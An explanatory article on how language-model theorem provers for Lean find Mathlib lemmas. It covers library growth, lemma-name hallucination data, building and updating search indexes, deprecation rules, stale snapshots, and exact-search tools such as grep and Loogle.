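# Premise retrieval tools for language-model theorem provers: how they find library lemmas, including recent ones

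## Why a prover needs to find lemmas it does not remember

Premise retrieval means searching a library of formal mathematics for results that help prove a given statement. People who write formal proofs have always had to do this, but it became a separate research subject once language models began to write such proofs. To cite a library result, a model needs its exact name, and the library keeps changing after the model's training ends.

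Most of this research concerns Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the software checks every step. Mathlib is the main community library of mathematics for Lean 4, the current version of the language. A declaration is any named item in a Lean library, such as a theorem, a definition or an instance (a recorded fact, such as "the integers form a ring", that Lean looks up automatically). A premise of a proof is a declaration that the proof uses, and a premise that is a proved statement is usually called a lemma.

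### One short proof in Lean

*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) describes how to prove a theorem in Lean. You import what you need from a library, write the statement, write a proof with tactics, and let Lean check it. Here is a small example, the theorem that there is a prime above every natural number.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
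  obtain ⟨p, hp, hprime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
  exact ⟨p, hp, hprime⟩
```

The line that begins with `theorem` names and states the result. The word `by` opens the proof. Lean then tracks a goal, or proof state, which consists of the statement left to prove and the hypotheses available at that point. This proof uses two tactics, which are commands that change or close a goal.

The tactic `obtain` uses the Mathlib lemma `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, which states that for any number m there is a prime p with m ≤ p. Here `obtain` applies the lemma to n + 1 and adds to the proof state a number p, the hypothesis `hp` that n + 1 ≤ p, and the hypothesis `hprime` that p is prime. The tactic `exact` then combines these into a complete proof. Lean defines n < p on the natural numbers as n + 1 ≤ p, so `hp` proves n < p, and no goal remains.

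Lean uses the tactics to build a much longer low-level proof. Trust in the whole system rests on its kernel, a small program that checks this proof against the rules of the logic. If a step fails, the file does not compile. The one exception is the placeholder `sorry`, which closes any goal and produces only a warning, so researchers who evaluate provers count a proof only if it compiles and contains no `sorry`. The check also applies only to the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that the project pins, and a proof that is correct for one version can break on another.

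All the mathematics in this example comes from the library. Without the lemma, a prover would have to redo Euclid's argument, for instance by taking a prime factor of n! + 1 and showing that it exceeds n. A prover that uses the lemma can still fail on details that have little to do with prime numbers. If it omits the final "s" of `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, Lean reports an unknown identifier. If it applies the lemma to n instead of n + 1, the hypothesis becomes n ≤ p and the last line fails.

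### How large the library is and how fast it grows

In August 2026 Rothgang put Mathlib at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the library's statistics page, as of 1 September 2026, for more than 400,000 theorems and definitions in roughly 10,000 files. An older version of that page, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, shows 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. The Lean community's retrospective, *2021*, and an earlier set of slides by Rothgang, *Growing mathlib*, from October 2025 at the latest, are better-dated points of comparison for the pace of growth.

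| Date | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 44,038 | 15,437 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 72,847 | 24,861 | 209 |
| October 2025 or shortly before | 230,000 | 116,000 | 650 |
| August 2026 | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 |

Mathlib gained 55,000 theorems between the last two rows, a period of ten months or somewhat more. That is about 5,000 new theorems a month, compared with 2,400 in 2021. Line counts are less informative, though people quote them more often. Mathlib passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, as van Doorn announced in *2 million* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat. Another user replied that the count was about 1.25 million without blank lines and comments.

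Net growth also understates how much Mathlib changes. In one week of May 2024, it gained 697 propositions and lost 83, gained 306 definitions and lost 19, and 830 files changed, according to statistics that Testa (2024) posted on the same chat.

### A proof that depends on three distant lemmas

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeanSearch v2*, a paper on a search system for Mathlib, that the library's size is a smaller obstacle to finding the right lemma than a mathematical one: the lemmas a proof needs often share no words with the statement to prove. Their example is a textbook exercise, to show that for every prime p the polynomial (x^p − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers, meaning it does not factor into two polynomials of lower degree with integer coefficients.

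The classical proof uses a substitution and Eisenstein's criterion. Under that criterion, a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is irreducible if a prime p divides all the other coefficients and p² does not divide the constant term. The quotient equals x^(p−1) + … + x + 1, whose coefficients are all 1, so the criterion does not apply directly. Substituting y + 1 for x gives ((y + 1)^p − 1)/y, which expands by the binomial theorem to y^(p−1) + p·y^(p−2) + … + p. The coefficients after the leading one are binomial coefficients divisible by p, and the constant term is p, so the criterion now applies. Because shifting the variable does not affect factorization, the original polynomial is also irreducible.

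This argument takes four lines on paper, but a Lean proof has to expand the shifted polynomial, compute its coefficients, prove the divisibility, and show that the original polynomial is irreducible because the shifted one is.

The alternative joins three results that Mathlib already has, each in a different module:

- `geom_sum_mul`, from the module on geometric sums, states that (1 + x + … + x^(n−1))(x − 1) = x^n − 1. This identifies the quotient with the sum.
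- `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime`, from the basic module on cyclotomic polynomials, states that the sum 1 + x + … + x^(p−1) is the p-th cyclotomic polynomial Φ_p. The roots of Φ_n are the primitive n-th roots of unity, the complex numbers whose n-th power is 1 and for which no smaller positive power is.
- `Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible`, from the module on roots of cyclotomic polynomials, states that Φ_n is irreducible over the integers for every n > 0.

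Chain them and the problem is over in one step after the algebra. Drop any one and the argument has a hole.

As Gao and colleagues stress, the exercise does not mention cyclotomic polynomials, but anyone who has taken an algebra course will probably make the connection, and a current language model will too. Neither can work out from the mathematics that Mathlib contains the irreducibility theorem in full generality, or that its name has a dot after "cyclotomic" where the neighboring lemma has an underscore. Other famous results have names that are even harder to guess. Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result in combinatorics, is `Finset.all_card_le_biUnion_card_iff_existsInjective'`, including the apostrophe.

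### Recall it, search for it, or prove it again

A prover that needs a fact in the middle of a proof has three options, and the one that takes the least work is to write down a lemma name from memory. This is the best option if the name is right. If it is wrong, compilation fails and the prover has to try again. For a model that writes a whole proof in one go without running Lean, a wrong name makes the whole proof fail.

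Each search uses a tool call, and the prover must phrase the query and read candidates that mostly turn out to be irrelevant. The results may also come from a different version of the library than the one the project uses. Lu and colleagues found that a coding agent (a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reacting to their output) did better with only its memory and plain text search of the files than with either of two weaker semantic search engines. They infer that, under a fixed budget, search helps only when the results are relevant enough to justify the effort of inspecting them.

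The remaining option is to prove the fact locally, as an auxiliary lemma in the same file. This takes more computation and makes the proof longer, with more places to go wrong, and the prover has to repeat the work each time a new problem needs the same fact. Sometimes there is no choice, because Mathlib does not have the result. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 321 advanced problems, has no formal statement for 23 of them because of gaps in the library. In Riemannian geometry, for example, Mathlib lacked both the specialized definitions and supporting results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality. A search tool can help in such cases only by showing early that the material is missing.

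When a result already exists in Mathlib, the library's norms favor citing it. Gao and colleagues point to the community's contribution guidelines, which prioritize generality and discourage duplicate code. Rothgang lists general definitions, weak hypotheses and strong conclusions among the library's values, and explains that Mathlib is monolithic because any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. Duplicate lemmas undermine this compatibility because some later results will build on one version and some on the other, and whoever changes the underlying definition has two proofs to repair. Human reviewers must approve every contribution, and they have good reason to send back a page of tactics that reproves a known result.

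The same preference for generality makes lemmas harder to recognize. Gao and colleagues note that a mathematician who wants a fact about convex sets in ordinary n-dimensional space may find that the library states it for an additive monoid E with a scalar action by a partially ordered semiring k. The familiar case follows immediately, but the library's statement does not contain the words "real" or "dimension".

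There is a serious argument that capable agents don't need good premise retrieval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong agent systems make up for a weak search tool by reformulating the query many times, or skip the search and prove the lemma themselves. Practice in 2026 supports this. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that more than a dozen researchers in his field have verified their papers in Lean with language models. One colleague, who had no experience with Lean before March 2026, has since produced several million lines of Lean code, compared with a little over two million in Mathlib, which hundreds of people wrote over nine years.

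How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Taylor uses fully automatic formalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct, and for that purpose it hardly matters if the file reproves a known lemma. Gao and colleagues reply that a proof that merely compiles is still some way from being efficient and idiomatic, and that closing this gap requires finding and using existing results. Their argument about wasted computation will probably weaken as proving requires fewer resources, but their argument about maintenance will not, because people and programs will still have to work with the code afterwards.

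### Where memory fails

The simplest failure is that a model cannot have memorized the names of theorems added to Mathlib after its training cutoff, the date its training data stops. People typically go on using a model for months after that date. At the pace of 2025–26, a model used one year past its cutoff was trained without 50,000 or 60,000 of the library's theorems, around a fifth of the total. It may still guess some of their names, because Mathlib's names tend to follow the wording of the statement.

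Knowledge from before the cutoff also becomes outdated. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025), an account of how the maintainers manage the library, describes generalizations, refactors and reorganizations as "exceedingly common". As a result of these changes, code written for one version may not compile with a newer one. The vast majority of the repairs are simple, and much of the work comes from renamed declarations and files. When maintainers rename a declaration, they keep a deprecation marker for several months. During this time, a prover's code still compiles with the old name, and Lean prints a warning that gives the new one. Once the marker is removed, the old name causes an error, and the error message does not give the new name.

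Restated results cause more trouble than renamed ones. Mathlib used to have a single class, `OrderedCommMonoid`, for commutative monoids with a compatible order. Baanen and colleagues describe how the maintainers split such bundled classes to speed up Lean's automatic inference. A theorem now has to assume a commutative monoid, a partial order and a separate `IsOrderedMonoid` property. A model trained on the older library will write the single assumption, and replacing one name with another does not fix it.

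Training data also mixes versions of Mathlib. In late 2024, Mathlib renamed its class of local rings from `LocalRing` to `IsLocalRing`. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model from early 2025, used `LocalRing.maximalIdeal` in one lemma of a proof attempt and `IsLocalRing` in the next. The attempt appears in *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a series of formal algebra benchmarks.

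That paper also has the most useful data on how often models get the library wrong. Mathematicians first read the natural-language reasoning that two models had produced on FATE-H, the 100 problems at honors or graduate level, and set aside the attempts whose mathematics was correct. Lean experts then examined why the formal proofs in this group had nevertheless failed. They called one class of error "Mathlib hallucinations" and distinguished three kinds within it:

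- The model cites a theorem, definition or instance that does not exist in Mathlib.
- The fact exists, but the model guesses its name wrongly, and Lean reports an unknown identifier.
- The name is right, but the model expects a different conclusion, argument order or return type, so the lemma does not fit the goal.

At least one of these three kinds of error appeared in 35 of 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialized in formal proof, and in 70 of 71 by DeepSeek-R1. One attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 contains two of them. The model was trying to show that a subgroup of index n contains a normal subgroup of index at most n!. It called a lemma that turns a subgroup of finite index into a finite quotient, but misjudged the lemma's form. Later it needed the fact that the kernel of a homomorphism is normal and wrote `MonoidHom.ker_normal`, but the name in Mathlib is `MonoidHom.normal_ker`.

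Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system that retrieves relevant theorems and accurate information about their types could improve results. The counts only partly support this. Errors in the use of Lean itself, such as wrong syntax or wrong predictions of what a tactic would do, were just as common, affecting 36 of 39 and 70 of 71 attempts, so correct lemma names alone would have fixed few of these proofs. Both models date from the first half of 2025 and wrote each proof in a single pass, with no compiler and no search. An agent that compiles its work gets an error for an unknown identifier within seconds and can respond to it. The figures therefore show how unreliable these two models' memory was when nothing corrected it, not the error rate of the agents in use at the end of 2026.

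A model also can't reliably catch such mistakes by rereading its own code. Yuan and colleagues tested whether language models could tell if snippets of Lean would compile. The models could often explain what the code meant, but they frequently misjudged whether Lean would accept it. The snippets were "junk theorems", chosen because they look wrong but compile, so the test is harder than everyday proof writing. Even so, because of the results, Yuan and colleagues used the real compiler in their own workflow instead of relying on a model to judge the syntax.

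### Two scores for a search tool

Researchers compare search tools by running queries for which they already know the wanted declarations and checking where those declarations rank in the results. Two scores are standard.

Recall@k is the share of wanted declarations that appear among the first k results, regardless of their order. If each query has one wanted declaration, average recall@k is the proportion of queries for which the tool found it in the first k results.

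The other score, nDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain), is also higher when wanted declarations rank nearer the top. A wanted declaration at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most k, and nothing otherwise. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for a perfect ranking, so it lies between 0 and 1. With only one wanted declaration, the perfect sum is 1 and the score equals that declaration's contribution, which is 1 at rank 1, about 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10.

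Two queries from Lu and colleagues, both for the Mathlib lemma that a constant function is even, show how Recall@10 and nDCG@10 differ. The lemma ranks first for a long, explicit description and seventh for the shorter "constant function invariant under input negation". Recall@10 is 1 for both queries, but nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.33. The second query fails for a person who reads only the top few results or an agent with room for five, and its Recall@5 would be 0.

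A tool that always ranks the wanted lemma third has a mean nDCG@10 of 0.5, and so does a tool that ranks it first in half of its searches and misses it in the rest. Their Recall@10 differs, at 1 for the first tool and 0.5 for the second.

Both scores give partial credit, which can make a tool look better than it is when a proof needs several lemmas at once. Suppose a search for the cyclotomic problem returned the three lemmas at ranks 1, 3 and 12. Recall@10 would be two thirds and nDCG@10 about 0.70, but the prover would still be missing a lemma it needs. Gao and colleagues therefore report a stricter measure alongside recall, which counts a query as covered only if the first k results contain everything that some complete proof requires.

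## Building the index and keeping it current

Most search engines for Mathlib search an index, a database built in advance from one version of the library (the index snapshot). They cannot find lemmas added to Mathlib after that version until somebody rebuilds the index. LeanSearch v2 is a good example of how such an index is built, because Gao and colleagues published the code, the data and an account of each step.

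A lemma about ordered structures illustrates the steps: if b ≤ c, then a · b ≤ a · c. Its name in Mathlib was `mul_le_mul_left'` until late 2025.

### Extracting the declarations

The first step uses Jixia, an open-source tool that analyzes Lean code one file at a time. It doesn't change the files, so it makes better use of Mathlib's cached builds, as its developers at Peking University explain in *jixia*. One plugin records each declaration's kind, arguments, return type and position in the file, as written in the source. Another records the result of elaboration, the step in which Lean fills in what the code leaves implicit. This record contains each declaration's full type and the other declarations it refers to.

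The source text alone would miss many declarations. In slightly shortened form, the example lemma used to begin like this:

```lean
@[to_additive add_le_add_left]
theorem mul_le_mul_left' [MulLeftMono α] (h : b ≤ c) (a : α) : a * b ≤ a * c
```

The tag in the first line makes Lean generate a second theorem, `add_le_add_left`, with addition in place of multiplication. Provers use it often, but no line in the file begins with `theorem add_le_add_left`. Structure definitions also generate declarations that are not written out in the file. When a file defines the class `Semigroup`, Lean also creates `Semigroup.mk`, which builds a semigroup from its parts, and `Semigroup.toMul`, which extracts the multiplication. The theorem `Semigroup.ext`, which is also generated, gives a criterion for two semigroup structures to be equal.

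Gao and colleagues therefore extended Jixia to extract these hidden declarations and to recover others from elaborated code. Their build also drops the many internal helpers that Lean generates, with names such as `_proof_1`, because nobody would cite them.

### Writing descriptions from the bottom up

The extracted lemma is still hard to find by searching for "multiplying both sides on the left keeps the inequality", because its statement relies on `MulLeftMono`, an uninformative name. Informalization solves this by having a language model write a plain-language description of each formal declaration. LeanSearch v2 uses Qwen3-32B for this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro when Qwen3-32B fails.

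The model describes each declaration after the ones it refers to, because if it saw only the name `MulLeftMono`, it would have to guess the meaning. To find this order, Gao and colleagues build a graph that links each declaration to the ones it refers to. For a theorem, they count only references in the statement, and for a definition, they also count those in the body. Lean does not allow circular references, so the graph has no cycles and the declarations fall into levels. The model first describes the declarations that depend on nothing else in the corpus, then those that depend only on the first level, and so on. When it reaches the example lemma, its prompt includes a description of `MulLeftMono`.

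LeanSearch's page for *Mathlib.Algebra.Order.Monoid.Unbundled.Basic*, from an older set of records, shows the result. The lemma is titled "Left multiplication preserves order in left-monotone structures", and the description explains in brackets what left-monotone means. The description makes the small error of assuming a partial order, while the formal statement in the Mathlib documentation requires only some relation written ≤.

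Unlike proofs, which Lean checks, these descriptions go unchecked. Soon after Asher (2026) announced a new version of his search engine LeanExplore in *LeanExplore update*, a user noticed that Gemini's description of the reflexive transitive closure of a relation had two elements in the wrong order. Asher corrected other problems within a day and considered a way for users to report wrong descriptions. Such mistakes matter more when descriptions are built from the bottom up, because a mistake in the description of a basic definition enters the prompt for everything that refers to that definition.

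The finished record in LeanSearch v2 holds the declaration's kind, full name, type signature, value (if it has one), source location, dependencies and description. Another model then turns the main parts of this record into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The embedded text includes a definition's value, because the value gives the definition its meaning, but leaves out a theorem's proof.

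The released code describes classes and structures only as context for other declarations and omits them from the final file, although Gao and colleagues count type classes as part of the searchable corpus in their paper. Anyone building their own index may want to check whether it includes them, because a search for the definition of a semigroup depends on it.

### What each change to the library requires

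Adding a lemma is the change that takes the least work. It requires extracting the lemma's file again, having the model write one description, computing one vector and inserting the record. The older records can stay as they are, even if existing proofs start to use the new lemma, because references inside proofs do not affect the descriptions.

Renaming a lemma doesn't change its mathematical content, so its description can usually stay. The name and source location need replacing, along with the signature of every declaration whose statement contains the old name. Few statements contain the name of a given lemma, but hundreds can contain the name of a definition. When `LocalRing` became `IsLocalRing`, for example, the signature changed for every theorem that assumes a local ring. Each of those theorems also needs a new vector, because the signature is part of the embedded text.

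Restating an item also makes its description obsolete. If the item is a definition, the descriptions of items that depend on it may be wrong too, and somebody has to regenerate them level by level up the graph. Splitting `OrderedCommMonoid` into separate assumptions was such a change.

Gao and colleagues document a full rebuild in four steps, from a fresh copy of Mathlib to a finished index. This avoids having to track changes, but the model has to describe hundreds of thousands of unchanged declarations again. For the first version of LeanSearch, the descriptions cost about $100 and the embeddings took three days to compute, according to lakesare's post *LeanSearch*. Somebody also has to update Jixia to the right Lean version first. The released code pins it to v4.28.0-rc1, the first release candidate for version 4.28.0, which is also the version of Mathlib that the index covers.

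LeanSearch v2 can index a new Mathlib snapshot without retraining, because neither of its search models was specially trained on Mathlib. LeanStateSearch, which takes a proof state as its query, does use a model trained on Mathlib. When Tao (2025) announced it in *Lean State Search* in March 2025, the plan was to keep the database current and perhaps retrain the model every half year. Its training data then came from Mathlib v4.10.0. Such a tool can have a new lemma in its database and still rank it badly, because the terms used to state the lemma were not in the model's training data.

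### Three dates that can disagree

When a prover uses search, the model's training cutoff limits which lemmas it can produce without searching, and the index snapshot limits which lemmas a search can return. The project's pinned version of Lean and Mathlib determines what compiles.

If the index was built from an older version of Mathlib than the project uses, lemmas added in between never appear in the results, however well the query is worded. The prover receives plausible but useless candidates rather than an error, and may re-prove a result that Mathlib already contains. The old index can also return names that Mathlib has since removed or kept only as deprecated aliases.

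If the index is newer than the project, a search can return a lemma that the project's copy of Mathlib does not have yet. The lemma appears in the online documentation, but Lean reports an unknown identifier when the prover uses it. The prover can then update the whole project, copy the lemma's proof into its own file, or look for a proof that doesn't need the lemma.

A current index can correct outdated names in the model's memory, but an index about as old as that memory will return the same outdated names and so appear to confirm them.

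### How Mathlib retires a name

The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* set the rules for deprecation markers, which keep old names working for a while. After a renaming, the old name becomes an alias with a date. If there is no direct replacement, the old declaration stays with a message that explains what to use instead. Anyone may delete either after six months. For example, the Mathlib documentation lists the theorem `lt_zero_of_zero_gt` as deprecated since 16 June 2025 in favor of `GT.gt.lt`, so contributors could delete it from 16 December 2025. Named instances can be renamed without an alias.

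The six-month period is a compromise. When Rothgang (2024) proposed a formal rule in *Deprecation policy*, contributors discussed periods from three months to a year. Testa asked for at least nine months, because people who teach with Lean often update their course material once a year. Others wanted to be able to delete old names sooner. By April 2025 contributors had settled on six months in practice, though an alias could be deleted after one month if there was a good reason.

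In the same thread, Shreyas Srinivas opposed hiding deprecated items in the documentation, partly because users might arrive there through "neural net search tools that are not retrained on every stable release". The concern also applies to current engines. Neither the stored record in LeanSearch v2 nor the result format of Lean Finder, the engine by Lu and colleagues, has a field for deprecation, so if a deprecated alias gets into such an index, it looks like any other lemma.

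The system does not fully handle names that are reused with a new meaning. The guidelines discourage renaming X to Y and W to X in the same change, but allow it, and then require an alias only for W. X can't be marked as deprecated because it is in use again. Kudryashov (2024), in *Deprecation & recycling lemma names*, ran into this with a lemma about tangent cones, and another contributor replied that Lean had no way to mark such a change. One workaround is to rename the old lemma, wait a release cycle, and then reuse its name. Kim Morrison suggested in March 2025 that projects should eventually be able to run renaming instructions automatically when they update, but noted that this would take a lot of work.

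### One lemma under old and new names

Mathlib's pull request 30242 made this kind of change to the example lemma and its relatives. On 27 November 2025 Guan, in *naming for `left` and `right`*, asked why `add_le_add_left` and `add_le_add_right` had swapped. Testa answered that the change seemed to bring them into line with the convention that "left" and "right" refer to the side that changes. The older LeanSearch records and the newer Mathlib documentation show the effect. All four lemmas assume b ≤ c.

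| Conclusion | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| a · b ≤ a · c | `mul_le_mul_left'` | `mul_le_mul_right` |
| b · a ≤ c · a | `mul_le_mul_right'` | `mul_le_mul_left` |
| a + b ≤ a + c | `add_le_add_left` | `add_le_add_right` |
| b + a ≤ c + a | `add_le_add_right` | `add_le_add_left` |

Mathlib tags a version for each Lean release, so you can tell roughly from a project's version number which names it has. Version 4.24, already in use in early November 2025, has the old names. Lean 4.26.0 came out on 13 December 2025, according to *Lean (proof assistant)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, so the later version 4.28.0 has the new names.

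Without search, a model with a mid-2025 training cutoff may try to prove a + b ≤ a + c with `add_le_add_left h a`, as it learned in training. In a project pinned to v4.28.0, Lean reports a type mismatch because the lemma now proves b + a ≤ c + a. The name still exists, so Lean gives no deprecation warning or "unknown identifier" error.

If the model uses a search engine whose index dates from v4.24.0, a query for the additive lemma can only return `add_le_add_left`, with a description that was correct for that version but is wrong for the project. A query for the multiplicative lemma returns `mul_le_mul_left'`. Nobody reused that name, so the guidelines call for an alias until about late May 2026. The proof compiles while the alias is in place, but the alias may be gone in a project pinned to a later version.

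In the reverse case, the project stays on v4.24.0 and the index moves to v4.28.0. A search for a + b ≤ a + c returns `add_le_add_right`, which is correct for v4.28.0, but in the older project the lemma with that name proves b + a ≤ c + a, so the types again do not match.

A prover that can run Lean can work around this. Testa tries "left" first and switches to "right" if the types do not match, and an agent can do the same in seconds. Guan saw a problem only for people updating existing code. The swap does more harm to a model that writes a whole proof without compiling it. The workaround also doesn't extend to most renamed lemmas, because they have no obvious second name to try.

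### How many lemmas an old snapshot hides

The MathlibQR benchmark makes it possible to measure how much the snapshot matters. It has 946 queries for 200 declarations, with up to six differently worded queries for each. Gao and colleagues built it on Mathlib v4.29.1, the latest release at the time, and tested LeanSearch v2, Lean Finder and LeanExplore, whose indexes came from other versions.

All three snapshots contain the target for 810 of the queries. At least one snapshot lacks it for the other 136, and all three lack it for 9 of those. Gao and colleagues use the 810 shared queries for their main comparison, which is fair if the aim is to compare ranking methods, but it leaves out the missing targets that users also encounter.

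Each query has one target, so multiplying Recall@100 by the number of queries gives the number of targets an engine found in its first 100 results.

| Engine | Recall@100 on 810 shared queries | Found | Recall@100 on all 946 | Found | Found among the other 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Finder | 0.875 | 709 | 0.750 | 709 | 0 |
| LeanSearch v2 | 0.858 | 695 | 0.812 | 768 | 73 |
| LeanExplore | 0.789 | 639 | 0.770 | 728 | 89 |

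Lean Finder's score of 0.750 on 946 queries works out to 709.5, so it could have found either 709 or 710 targets. Its score of 0.757 on the 937 queries with a target in at least one snapshot gives 709. As far as the rounded scores can show, it found none of the other 136 targets. It found seven out of eight on the shared queries, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the misses. The index that Gao and colleagues tested almost certainly did not contain these declarations.

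This changes the order of the engines. On the shared queries, Lean Finder has the best Recall@100 of the three, and LeanExplore has by far the worst. On the full set, LeanExplore overtakes Lean Finder, although it ranks results no better than before.

The index also limits what better ranking can achieve. Even with a perfect model, Lean Finder's index could have reached a Recall@100 of at most 810/946, or 0.856. Finding the missing declarations requires a newer index, because a reranker (a slower model that reorders the first search's results) can't add them, and neither can rewording the query.

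Experts chose the 200 declarations in MathlibQR, eight from each of 25 top-level folders, to cover the library evenly rather than to test recent additions. Even so, 29 were missing from at least one snapshot. For a prover working in an area under active development, the missing share will probably be larger.

Some targets may be missing for reasons other than the index's age. The extraction step may have skipped a declaration, or an old index may hold it under an earlier name, in which case it would count as missing if the scoring compares names. LeanExplore found more of the 136 than LeanSearch v2 despite its weaker results elsewhere, which suggests that its index contained more of them.

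### Which version the public engines serve

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, has raised this problem repeatedly. In May 2025, LeanExplore indexed v4.19.0 while Mathlib was already on a release candidate for 4.20, and he asked in Asher's thread *Discussion* (2025) whether the engine would keep up. Asher replied that he had written the code to make updates easy and wanted to follow at least the stable releases, which Buzzard thought was probably enough. In November, Buzzard welcomed a new engine, LeanDex, in Bailey's *Discussion Thread for LeanDex* (2025). It covered the current v4.24, but he wondered how long that would last, since falling behind had been the weak point of every earlier semantic engine.

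The engines' own pages and announcements give the following versions and update plans.

| Engine | Mathlib version | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Loogle | Exact revision on its page (02b1c3b) | No schedule given |
| LeanSearch v2 | v4.28.0-rc1 for the published index | No schedule given |
| Lean Finder | v4.28.0 by default; v4.24.0 and v4.19.0 on request | No schedule given |
| LeanExplore | v4.19.0 in May 2025; new release of the engine in January 2026 | Aims to follow stable releases |
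| LeanStateSearch | Two versions available in March 2025 | Database to follow Mathlib; model perhaps every half year |

Loogle, which searches by name and by the shape of a statement, gives the most exact identification of its snapshot, but a reader has to look up the revision to learn its date. Its code follows new Lean releases. The entry *loogle* (2026) in Reservoir, Lean's package registry, shows a build from 22 April 2026 on Lean v4.30.0-rc1.

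An index can lag far behind even when its developers are active. According to Lean Finder's page, its default index, for Mathlib, is seven Lean versions behind its index for a second library, Tau Ceti, which is at v4.35.0-rc3. Lean has lately released about one version a month, so at Mathlib's recent pace of 5,000 new theorems a month, the default index would lack around 35,000 theorems that a project on v4.35 can use.

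### Hosted or local

A hosted engine requires no installation, but its operators choose the snapshot and models. The public LeanSearch site, for example, uses a smaller reranker than the one used for its published scores, to save money. Lean Finder's service needs no key, but it limits users to five requests in ten seconds. After a quiet period, requests can also fail for a minute or two while the model loads, and an agent could mistake that failure for a search that found no lemmas.

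Downloading an engine removes the dependence on someone else's server but does not update the index. Gao and colleagues offer a ready-made index for download, which stays at v4.28.0-rc1. Serving it locally takes at least two GPUs, one for the embedding model and one for the reranker. Asher provides a local version of LeanExplore and put its dataset online in January 2026.

An index is certain to match the project's pinned version of Mathlib only if the user builds it from the project's own files. Such an index can also include lemmas proved in the project, which no public index of Mathlib contains. frenzymath's *LeanSearch* describes the first LeanSearch as a search engine for Lean projects in general, and PhyslibSearch is a similar tool for PhysLib, a physics library. Indexing a small project takes few resources, but indexing all of Mathlib requires the full build, repeated each time the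 project moves to a new version, unless the prover relies on tools that read the project directly and need no descriptions.

As a compromise, Lean Finder keeps several snapshots, and its developers tell users to pick the one that matches their project so that the names it returns exist there. A project on v4.26.0 has no exact match and must choose between v4.24.0 and v4.28.0. The newer snapshot is probably better for an agent that compiles its work, because Lean immediately reports an error if the agent uses a lemma that the project does not have yet. If a lemma is missing from the older snapshot, the agent gets no sign that the search missed it.

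## Searching by name, symbol and shape

Exact search compares a query directly with the names and formal statements in a library, so it needs no plain-language descriptions. Most exact-search tools can run on the project's own copy of Mathlib, so their results match the version the project has pinned. But the user has to know something precise about the lemma, such as part of its name, a symbol in it or the shape of its statement.

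### Text search and guessable names

Lake, Lean's build tool, downloads Mathlib's source files into every project that depends on it, in the folder `.lake/packages/mathlib`. The project compiles against these files, so a text search there cannot return a lemma from the wrong version. Any agent that can run shell commands can use it:

```
grep -rn "infinite_primes" .lake/packages/mathlib/Mathlib
```

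This prints the line that declares `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` and every line that uses it. The uses show how other proofs call the lemma.

The user has to guess part of the name. Mathlib's naming rules are meant to make that possible and to help with tab completion, according to an early version of the Lean community's style guidelines. A theorem's name often just describes its conclusion, as in `mul_zero` for a · 0 = 0 (Avigad, *Mathlib naming conventions*). Hypotheses follow the word "of", so `lt_of_le_of_ne` proves a < b from a ≤ b and a ≠ b. Symbols keep their written order, so the theorem that −a · −b = a · b is named `neg_mul_neg`. Capitalization also helps, since Mathlib's guide for Lean 4 prescribes lower case with underscores for theorems and `UpperCamelCase` for types and structures.

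The naming rules don't always produce a useful name. Bhat (2025), in *Naming convention*, asked what to call the statement f(k + 1) ≤ f(k) + 1. Applied literally, the rules give `f_succ_le_f_succ`, which has the same words on both sides. Van Doorn replied that the rules are somewhat flexible and that an established mathematical term is better where one exists, which is why commutativity of addition is `add_comm` and not `add_eq_add`. The prime lemma, `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, is also named for its meaning, so a search for "exists_prime" misses it but finds Bertrand's postulate, `Nat.exists_prime_lt_and_le_two_mul`.

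Even the words used in names can change. In version 4.34.0, Lean (2026) adopted `ite` as the spelling for "if … then … else" in names, so the familiar `if_pos` and `if_neg` became `ite_eq_left` and `ite_eq_right`. The old names still work as deprecated aliases.

Text search can also miss a lemma whose name the user knows. The file with the prime lemma opens the namespace `Nat` and then declares `exists_infinite_primes` without the prefix, so a search for `theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes` finds nothing. Lemmas that Lean generates from a `to_additive` tag are harder to find, because the tag can leave out the additive name. Replacing `add` with `mul` and `zero` with `one` to search for the multiplicative version usually finds the right line.

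The search bar in Mathlib's online documentation does cover generated names, and it matches names more loosely. The Lean community's *searching for theorems in mathlib* gives the example of a search for "foobar", whose top result was `FGModuleCat.obj_carrier`. That name contains the query's letters in order but not consecutively. However, the documentation follows current Mathlib, not the version a project pins.

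### Loogle's filters

Loogle searches the statements that Lean has already processed, so it handles namespaces, line breaks and generated declarations correctly. Its page documents five kinds of filter.

| Filter | Example | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | `Real.sin` | Statements that mention the sine function |
| Part of a name | `"differ"` | Names that contain "differ" |
| Subexpression | `_ * (_ ^ _)` | Statements that contain a product whose second factor is a power |
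| Conclusion | `⊢ tsum _ = _ * tsum _` | Lemmas that conclude that an infinite sum equals something times an infinite sum |
| Kind | `⊢ (_ : Prop)` | Theorems, as opposed to definitions that provide data |

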